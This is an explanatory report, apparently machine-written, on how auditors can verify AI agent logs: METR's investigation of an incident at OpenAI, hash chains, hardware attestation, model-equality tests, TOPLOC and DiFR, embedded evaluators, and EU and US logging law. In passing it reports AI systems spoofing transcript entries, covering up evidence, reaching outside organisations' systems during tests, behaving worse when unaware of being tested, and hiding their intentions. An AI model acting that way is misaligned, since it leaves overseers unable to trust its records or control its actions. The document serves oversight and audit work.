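The other main objection is that the investigators weren't independent enough. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. It also withheld details about how it had trained and used HPIM. Critics pointed out that METR also depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access to future incidents. Some called for investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the US agency that investigates plane crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary.

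METR addresses part of this in its report. It states that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the API credits. It admits that its awareness of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI went beyond the two days it had first agreed to and provided much more data when the investigators showed that theirs was incomplete.

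The objection about scope is stronger than the one about redactions. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement that the redactions were harmless, but the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI. The agreed scope excluded whole questions, including some that OpenAI may have had the data to answer.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has made redactions. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company's redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

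### How the access compared with METR's own list

METR published its view of what such an investigation requires on 28 July, a day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Investigators would examine what happened, including whether agents deceived people or worked together. They would also examine the root causes, such as whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The table compares the access METR proposed with the access the investigators received.

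| Access on METR's list | Access in the Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Running the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, not HPIM |
| Full transcripts | About 1,300, nearly complete for the main board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ablations, which remove one factor to see whether the behaviour changes | None on HPIM |

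Six of the seven questions in the agreement closely matched questions on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. METR acknowledged in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was a narrower one.

METR's next investigation has broader terms and covers four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, the agreement lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with it. The work was to last eight weeks, with a possible extension. Transcripts from other periods could help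 METR judge whether the incidents belong to a wider pattern, a question the agreement with OpenAI had excluded.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR's investigation, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, this result depends on an AI system's ability to recognise misbehaviour by models of its own family.

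METR doesn't appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by 23 November. Anthropic announced the agreement on 9 September, so eight weeks from that date would have ended in early November. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that it was a separate study of AI's role in the company's research. METR's list of updates still showed no report on the incidents on 23 November, though this isn't conclusive because the list also omits the August report on Hugging Face.

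## How can a monitor know that a log is complete and unaltered?

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts could find an incident only if the transcripts had recorded it accurately. The furniture manufacturer's auditor makes a similar assumption when reading the log of Tuesday's order. Trusting a log means trusting that it has four separate properties:

- Nobody has altered the entries since the software wrote them.
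- No entry is missing.
- The entries came from the stated system, including the stated version of the model.
- The entries describe what happened.

A log can be unaltered and still be inaccurate. If the harness recorded €60,000 for an order that reached Brook as €66,000, a perfectly preserved log will still contain the error. The protections below support different properties of a log.

| Protection | Unaltered? | Nothing missing? | From the stated system? | True? |
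|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain: linked codes, with the last one kept elsewhere | Yes, once the code has left | Only shows later deletions | No | No |
| Independent records: other systems' logs of the same events | Where the records overlap | For events another system also logs | Partly, through account and machine names | Where the records overlap |
| Hardware attestation: a processor's signed statement of which program it is running | Only if the program protects its log | Only if the program logs everything | Yes, for the program | No |
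| Statistical test of the model | No | No | For the service at the time of the test | No |
| Recomputing the model's work | Partly, for text the model wrote | Can show that a call's context is incomplete | Yes, for the model and its settings | No |

### A chain of three entries

Hashes, the short codes that CoIn uses to commit a provider to one text, can also protect a log. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash.

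A toy hash function shows how this works. It multiplies the previous entry's code by 10, adds the new entry's amount in thousands of euros, divides the total by 97 and keeps the remainder. For the first entry, the previous code is set to 0.

| Entry | Amount | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arden's quote | 57 | 10 × 0 + 57 = 57 | 57 |
| Brook's quote | 60 | 10 × 57 + 60 = 630 | 48 |
| Order with Brook | 60 | 10 × 48 + 60 = 540 | 55 |

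On Tuesday evening the harness sends the last code, 55, to an outside accountant. In November the log lists Arden's quote as 61, which would make Brook the cheaper supplier. The auditor recomputes the codes from this log and gets 61, 88 and 67. The last code doesn't match the accountant's 55, so the log has changed since Tuesday evening. Deleting any of the three entries would also have changed the last code.

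The last code alone doesn't show which entry changed. If the accountant had received a code after every entry, the auditor would see that the chains differ from the first entry onward. The code also has to be stored where people with access to the log can't change it, because a recomputed chain looks as valid as the original.

With only 97 possible codes, roughly one random change in 97 would go unnoticed. SHA-256, a common hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

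Suppose the agent also asked Calder for a discount on Tuesday and the harness never logged the request. The three entries still give 55, and the check succeeds. If the harness had misread Arden's quote as 61, the accountant would have received 67 on Tuesday, and every later check would confirm 67. The chain protects whatever the software wrote, starting when the accountant receives the code. A manufacturer can reveal interruptions by having the software add an entry every minute even when nothing happens, but these entries don't reveal an event that the software was never set up to log.

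### Records outside the agent's reach

To find out about the unlogged request to Calder, the auditor needs a record from another system. The tool that sends the agent's e-mails can log each request in full. A network gateway, which all traffic passes through on its way out of the company, can log the time, the destination and the amount of data, though encryption usually hides the content. The service at the other end, such as the certificate register or Brook's order system, can log what arrived.

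These records may provide a different kind of evidence from the harness's log, not just different details. *Mind the Gap* (Holmwood, 2026), a vendor's study of coding agents, found that two of the three places where such an agent can be observed describe what should happen. For example, an entry for a tool call may show only that the harness requested the call. The receiving service's log is better evidence that the request arrived.

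The auditor could line up the records for Tuesday as follows:

| Time | Harness log | Gateway log | Receiving service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:31 | Certificate query about Brook | Connection to the register | Register: query about Brook |
| 9:44 | – | Connection to Calder's server | Calder: request for a discount |
| 9:50 | Approval from a manager | – | Company mail server: no such message |
| 9:52 | Order for €60,000 | Connection to Brook's server | Brook: order for €60,000 |

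The 9:44 row shows an event that is missing from the harness's log. The 9:50 row shows an approval that is in the harness's log but has no matching record elsewhere, so the auditor should ask the manager whether the approval ever existed or came by some other route. Clocks on different machines rarely agree exactly, so matching entries is much easier if every system logs the same order number.

A monitor can also use two incomplete logs to estimate how many events are missing from both. Suppose that over a month the harness logged 90 outside connections, the gateway logged 80, and 72 appear in both logs. The harness logged 72 of the gateway's 80, or 90%. If it also logged 90% of all connections, there were 90 ÷ 0.9 = 100 in total. The two logs together contain 98 distinct connections, so about two are missing from both.

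This estimate assumes that the two logs miss connections independently. It fails if someone runs an agent on a laptop outside the company network, where neither log would record it. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident made a similar comparison when they traced messages on the agents' board to transcripts.

Outside records don't cover events that stay inside the harness. For example, nothing passed through the gateway when the agent rewrote its March note about Arden. The provider may have a second copy of the context the harness sent with each call, but only until its retention period ends.

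An independent record is only useful if the agent can't change it. METR argued in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (6 October 2026) that organisations should treat observability tools as security-critical infrastructure because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The spoofed entries in the Hugging Face transcripts are one reason not to assume a transcript is accurate.

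For the manufacturer, treating logs this way would mean protecting them as it protects its payment system. The agent's account could add entries but not edit or delete them. The staff who run the agents would not administer the logs, any change to the logging settings would need a second person's approval, and an alarm would go off if a source stopped sending entries. The manufacturer would also pay someone to look for weaknesses, which is worth the money, judging by the results at companies with far more expertise. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The later exercise at OpenAI also found vulnerabilities.

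### What a processor can sign

Even if the harness's log matches everyone else's, the auditor may not know which program wrote it. Hardware attestation can answer this. It depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that other software on the machine, including the operating system, is not supposed to be able to read or change. The procedure works like this:

1. The auditor sends the machine a new random number, so that an old statement can't pass for a current one.
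2. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded into the protected area. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement and the random number with a secret key that depends on the chip maker.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, then compares the measurement with the hash of a program that someone has reviewed.

If both checks succeed, the reviewed program was loaded. The program can create a signing key inside the protected area and have the processor include the public key in the statement. The auditor can then use the public key to check that later log entries came from that program.

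The auditor no longer has to trust the manufacturer's system administrators, but still has to trust the chip maker, which designed the protected area and vouches for the keys. The auditor also has to trust whoever reviewed the source code, and needs evidence that the reviewed code produces the program with that measurement. A flaw in the chip or the program could make the result unreliable without changing the signature.

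Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show whether its logging policy is good. An attested version of the software that cut off the certificate's expiry date on Tuesday would still cut it off, even though the auditor would have strong evidence that the program ran as written. The program will also log the wrong date if the register sends it, because running in a protected area doesn't make incoming data accurate.

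A provider could run its models in such an environment and include the weights in the measurement. A customer can't set this up through the API, so it needs another way to check which model it is getting.

### Testing a model through its answers

A provider can unintentionally run the wrong model or a faulty one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It kept the software from picking the most likely tokens, which put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The paper also cites a comparison of companies that serve Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, in which some services were only 61–72% similar to the reference version on a coarse measure of tool use.

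A customer who sees only text can compare the service's answers with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin formalized this comparison in 2024 as Model Equality Testing. It compares samples of complete replies from the two sources, position by position, to test whether both samples could have come from the same distribution.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers harder cases for such audits, including services that quantise the model and services that use a substitute for only some requests. Simple comparisons can fail here because the output also depends on the settings and the provider's other software. A 2025 test by Zhu and colleagues typically draws 100 replies per prompt from a local copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues report that it couldn't reliably distinguish 8-bit versions of a model from the original.

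*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest test, which is much cheaper to run. It is designed for relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models. The researchers ask simple multiple-choice questions, such as a request to pick a number or a colour at random, because models have strong and distinctive preferences in such choices. They ask five questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source.

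The comparison for each question uses a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the differences between the observed counts and the counts one would expect if both sources were the same:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Suppose the trusted model picked "blue" 700 times and "green" 300 times, while the relay picked "blue" 20 times and "green" 30 times. Overall, 720 of the 1,050 answers are "blue", so the expected number of "blue" answers from the relay is about 34 out of 50. The four terms add up to about 19.9. If both sources were the same, a value that high would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 audits.

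Each question gives a probability of this kind, called a p-value, and a second formula combines the five:

T = average of tan[π(½ − p)]

A p-value of 0.5 contributes nothing to T, while one of 0.001 contributes about 318. If four questions have p-values of 0.5 and one has a p-value of 0.001, T is about 318/5, or 64, and the combined p-value is 0.005. One question that distinguishes the models is therefore enough, even if the other four don't.

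Miao and colleagues tried the test on every pairing of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In most of the 240 cases where one model replaced another, the average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001. For the four models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048, plus a one-time cost of up to $0.96 to collect the trusted answers.

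The test has a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. A manufacturer that audited an honest relay every month would have about a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

More seriously, ordinary changes in settings can also make the test reject a service. When Miao and colleagues kept the DeepSeek model but added an instruction to answer in lowercase or in a fixed data format, for example, the test rejected it 99–100% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, small changes led to rejection in at most 31% of audits. A rejection therefore shows that the service behaves differently from the reference, but the cause may be a hidden instruction rather than a different model. The manufacturer should also send the questions straight to the API, since its own harness adds a long system prompt.

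Most of these tests took their trusted answers from the model's official API, but the furniture manufacturer buys directly from the provider and uses that same API, so it has no independent version to compare with. It could store a set of answers now and check later whether the service has changed. An audit in November also can't establish which model wrote Tuesday's tokens.

### Recomputing part of the run

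Someone with the model's weights can check the recorded tokens by replaying the run and testing only whether the recomputed numbers fit the record.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider saves a small fingerprint of the activations while the model runs. Every 32 tokens, the software takes the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer and encodes them in 258 bytes. It uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. A verifier later feeds the same text through the model and checks whether the values agree closely enough. If the model had written all 100,000 tokens of the run in the earlier storage calculation, the fingerprints would take about 800 KB, compared with 200 GB for the activations.

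In their own tests, Ong and colleagues detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. In one test, a hidden instruction that only told the model to praise tacos caused at least 67 of the 128 values to disagree in size, while differences in chips and software had caused at most 28 to disagree. A record that omits the provider's hidden instruction could therefore fail the check, which would show the auditor that the context on file is incomplete.

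Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small prompt edits and slight additional training are much harder to detect. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models doesn't work for subtle changes such as quantisation. The fingerprints seem to contain enough information, because a classifier trained on them detected 4-bit quantisation from a few tokens. A verifier who tunes the threshold to each model should do better.

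A matching fingerprint shows that the stated model processed the text but doesn't prove that the model wrote it. Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, also checks how the tokens were chosen. Sampling software commonly adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it.

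Suppose the model's scores were 2.0 for "Brook" and 1.5 for "Arden", and the seed gives noise of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second. At a temperature of 1, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the software should have picked "Arden". If the log contains "Arden", the gap is 0. If it contains "Brook", the gap is 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. Rounding can cause an occasional gap, so the verifier averages the gap over many tokens.

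More than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider and verifier used the same settings. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the key-value cache at lower precision, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. On one of the three models, the method detected a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when both sides used the same hardware, but not when results from different chips were mixed. Logs meant to support this check should therefore include the seed, the sampling settings, the type of chip and the software version.

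The 2% of tokens that don't match also make tampering harder to detect. In a transcript with 5,000 generated tokens, up to 100 could differ without tampering, so one altered word might not stand out. A hash chain is far better at detecting such a change. *DiFR* offers a second method, Activation-DiFR, which compresses activations into fingerprints and needs no shared seed. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but like TOPLOC it can't check the sampling.

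| | Miao and colleagues' test | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier needs | Answers from the service and a trusted source | Weights, full text and saved fingerprints | Weights, full text, sampling settings and seed |
| Accuracy in the researchers' tests | Over 99.5% for four models | No errors | AUC above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation |
| Cost | Up to $0.048 per audit | 8 bytes per token; 81 milliseconds to check a reply from a 13-billion-weight model | One pass of the text through the model; nothing extra for the provider |
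| Can it check Tuesday's tokens? | No | If the provider saved fingerprints on Tuesday | If the seed and settings survive |

TOPLOC and *DiFR* tested models that have published weights and are far smaller than the one the supplier agent would use. For a closed model, the provider would have to run the check itself or give an outside verifier access to the model. *DiFR* doesn't test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by having a smaller one draft its tokens, and TOPLOC can't detect it.

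Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to share the weights, because they let a provider prove mathematically that it carried out a computation without revealing the secret numbers in it. But they require a lot of computing. Ong and colleagues estimate that for a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-weight model, one such system would need 23 days to generate the proof and another 18 days to check it.

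## Why is not everything logged and shared, and what does the law require?

An auditor can check a log or recompute part of a run only if someone kept the record and lets the auditor read it. Companies have several reasons to keep or share less, some of them good. Most are reasons to limit who can read a record or how long it is kept, rather than reasons not to make one.

### Reasons to keep or show less

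The supplier agent's transcript contains confidential prices from Arden and Calder. A customer-service agent's transcript would contain names, addresses and complaints. Agents also pick up passwords, some of which have ended up in encrypted reasoning blocks that developers published. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, even an audit should be necessary and proportionate when it processes personal data. The manufacturer could keep the full text for an auditor and give everyone else a redacted copy. Redaction won't satisfy people who object to the storage itself, so the full copy also needs a deletion date.

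Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider stores none of a customer's prompts or replies, so it can't leak them and a court can't make it hand them over. But if the customer's agent later turns out to have done something harmful, the provider can't review those exchanges. The customer can keep its own log, but the log won't include the readable reasoning, because the customer never received it.

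One compromise is to delay deletion, as Anthropic does with its 30-day minimum for its most powerful models. But 30 days is short for an investigation. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident received their fullest set of transcripts 39 days after the agents started work. A deletion schedule therefore needs a rule that suspends it as soon as someone reports an incident.

Providers also hide reasoning because competitors could train their own models on it, a technique called distillation. DeepSeek distilled its own R1 model into smaller ones. But distillation takes many examples, so letting an auditor read the reasoning from one run in a supervised room would give competitors almost nothing to train on. The risk of copying is therefore a weak reason to withhold that reasoning from the auditor, though it is a fair reason to withhold reasoning from customers in general.

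A complete log store is also an attractive target, because a single break-in exposes everything in it. The intruder could be one of the agents whose activity it records. One precaution is to delete the text after ninety days and keep only the hashes. If Brook or the provider later produces a copy of a deleted entry, the auditor can check that it matches the original. The hashes conceal long entries well, but someone could recover a short one, such as a price, by hashing every likely value until one matches.

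Reading the logs takes far more work than storing them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators acknowledged they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents". By the earlier calculation, the manufacturer's forty agents produce 16 MB of tokens a day, or less than 6 GB a year. The manufacturer can keep all of it and limit the work by reading only the runs that a complaint or an alarm points to.

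The last worry is that showing raw reasoning to customers gives a developer a motive to train it to be polite and free of embarrassing remarks. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that such training can teach a model to hide its intentions instead of abandoning them. The developer can remove much of that motive by showing customers a summary and saving the full text for auditors. The problem returns if the developer trains the model to avoid whatever the auditors complained about, so an audit agreement should prohibit this.

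### How far inside does an auditor need to go?

An auditor may also want to examine the system itself. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access, which allows only queries, is insufficient for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor has to guess which ones to try and will tend to miss rare failures. A developer that knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanation of a choice may also not match what produced the choice.

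Their example is a model that might tell conservative and liberal users what each group wants to hear. An auditor with black-box access can compare the model's answers to both groups, but matching answers are weak evidence about questions the auditor didn't ask. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model doesn't treat the groups differently. The test is less useful when the classifier succeeds, because the activations may contain information that the model doesn't use.

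White-box access also lets the auditor train the model further, to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back. With outside-the-box access, an auditor can trace a fault to the training data or concentrate on risks the developer's tests missed. Casper and colleagues add that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it can lead regulators and the public to trust a system that doesn't deserve it.

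Cen and Alur first ask a different question, whether the evidence is about the right system. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can lead to many different models, depending on the developers' other choices. Someone who sees only these materials may find bad practice but can't be sure how the finished model behaves. The finished model's answers are direct evidence of its behavior, so Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access. This access also reveals no code or data, and the same test can work on many systems. They compare it to crash-testing a car. An auditor with the weights can also inspect every component.

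They also suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the auditor sends the supplier agent 100 pairs of quotes, identical except for the names Arden and Brook, and the agent picks Brook 55 times. An agent with no preference would pick Brook at least that often about 18% of the time, so at the usual 5% threshold the auditor hasn't proved favouritism. Now suppose the manufacturer instead has to prove that its agent picks Brook less than 60% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 60% would pick Brook 55 times or fewer in about 18% of such tests, so the manufacturer hasn't proved its case either, and whichever side bears the burden of proof loses on this evidence.

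Cen and Alur accept that black-box access can't reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice, and Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. The two papers disagree about how much more access an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary and creates its own risks. Casper and colleagues think developers can contain those risks, and that closer scrutiny requires more access.

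Evidence from agents since 2024 favours Casper and colleagues over Cen and Alur, who describe the results of black-box audits as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in the blackmail experiment when researchers suppressed its recognition of the test, and the harness greatly affected behaviour in OpenAI's preliminary test. An auditor's queries are therefore a reliable guide only if the agent runs in its normal harness and doesn't change its behaviour because it recognises the audit.

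Different kinds of access suit different questions about the supplier agent:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does the agent now prefer Brook when the quotes are identical? | Black-box access |
| How close was a choice between Brook and Arden? | Grey-box access, if it includes token probabilities |
| Was the idea of a late delivery active in the model when it chose? | White-box access and the stored tokens |
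| Did training reward a preference for certain suppliers? | Outside-the-box access to training data and methods |
| Which notes did the model receive on Tuesday? | The log of Tuesday's run |

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to provide deep access without leaks. An auditor could run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the weights, or develop the analysis on a mock model and have the developer run it on the real one. A developer could also host auditors in a secure room on its premises, much as nuclear facilities receive in-person visits from the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors. Auditors could follow confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules modeled on those in financial auditing. But some requests that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a procedure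 for settling disputes over individual requests.

### Auditors on company premises

In 2026 AI companies began to let selected outsiders see much more than the public does. METR (2026) received the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed whether the cuts in the public version were justified. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public text and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. That statement is useful to readers who can't see the redacted material, provided they trust METR.

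The summer pilot at OpenAI, in which METR and Redwood Research examined the company's monitoring, had stricter terms. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the building. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the public summary couldn't tell how much was missing.

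In September the heads of both companies promised to go further and host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for an extended period. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted them to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing unnamed sources, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

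Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR has the highest level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

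OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR is assessing misbehaviour in one large training run, and Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire is analysing models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI are the most detailed:

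| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material it considers a security risk, a trade secret or technically infeasible to share |
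| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves the staff in advance; if others make contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports, including questions Apollo couldn't assess |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential material, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

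Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. It will generally try to share details of the architecture when they really matter, after an internal review. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison isn't perfect. Bank examiners work for the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR and can choose someone else next time.

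Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that someone had deleted a set of transcripts, and Apollo had no other evidence and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions. This is better than publishing nothing, but readers wouldn't learn about the deletion.

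Critics say OpenAI's terms fall far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, notes that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but objects that none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

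Anthropic's arrangements have drawn criticism too. The first embedded evaluator it named was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, points out that Anthropic is paying for this work and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for risk assessments, although it accepts model access and tokens from the companies.

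The limits on messages and conversations are especially serious for anyone trying to reconstruct an incident. An outsider can't ask for a log they don't know exists, and staff are the people most likely to mention it. Even full employee-level access covers only what the company has kept and still lets its employees use. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the main model involved.

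### What the law requires

All these arrangements are voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as linking its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies agreed to independent assessments in that accord, but it isn't legally enforceable. As of December 2026, the main legal duties come from the EU's AI Act and a few US state laws.

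| Law | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of these systems keep the logs under their control for at least six months | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use these systems do the same | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Providers of general-purpose models give the European Commission access for an evaluation if it asks | Applies since August 2026 |
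| California's SB 53 | Large developers submit summaries of risks from internal use and report serious incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and registration | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act's logging duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include those with listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and safety components in certain regulated products. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. Choosing a supplier of steel brackets isn't a listed use, so the duties wouldn't cover the supplier agent even after those dates. They would cover an agent that the manufacturer used to shortlist job applicants.

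Article 12 describes the purpose of the logs more than their contents. The events recorded must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. The article lists minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

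The six-month minimum in Articles 19 and 26 applies only to logs that the company controls, and other laws, particularly data protection laws, can set a different period. Keeping logs for six months would have preserved the record of the supplier agent's order, but not of the March delivery, which was eight months old by the time of the audit.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the strongest right of access. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it requested aren't enough to check compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including to source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 92 covers access to the model and doesn't regulate what the provider recorded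 beforehand.

None of these four articles expressly requires anyone to keep chains of thought, activations or old weights. A regulator could argue that Article 12 requires logging an agent's reasoning when it is needed to identify a risk, but the text leaves this open. Article 18 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, which isn't the same as keeping a working copy of the model. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories with the most powerful models agree to give independent evaluators access to chains of thought where they are available. This access helps evaluators test the model now but doesn't preserve the reasoning from past runs.

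Companies' internal use of their own models, as in the Hugging Face incident, is harder for regulators to see. Kwon and Casper (2026) examined how the laws treated such use as of January 2026 in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. They think the AI Act probably covers it, because the Act applies to systems a company puts into service for its own use, except those built solely for scientific research. But providers must submit a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For purely internal systems, the main document is a general safety framework.

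The California and New York laws explicitly address internal use. Developers submit quarterly summaries under both, but the summaries don't include the underlying test data, and neither law provides a way to verify them independently. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the US, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time. Illinois requires audits, which could help with verification. But an auditor can only check a company's summary against records the company has kept, so an audit requirement also needs a retention requirement.

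A technical standard could specify what belongs in a log where the laws don't. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on AI system logging. In 2025 it reached the draft international standard stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on the text. ISO standards are voluntary. Following this one would give a company a legal presumption that it meets the AI Act's logging requirements only if the standard were adopted at European level and the Commission listed it in the EU's Official Journal.
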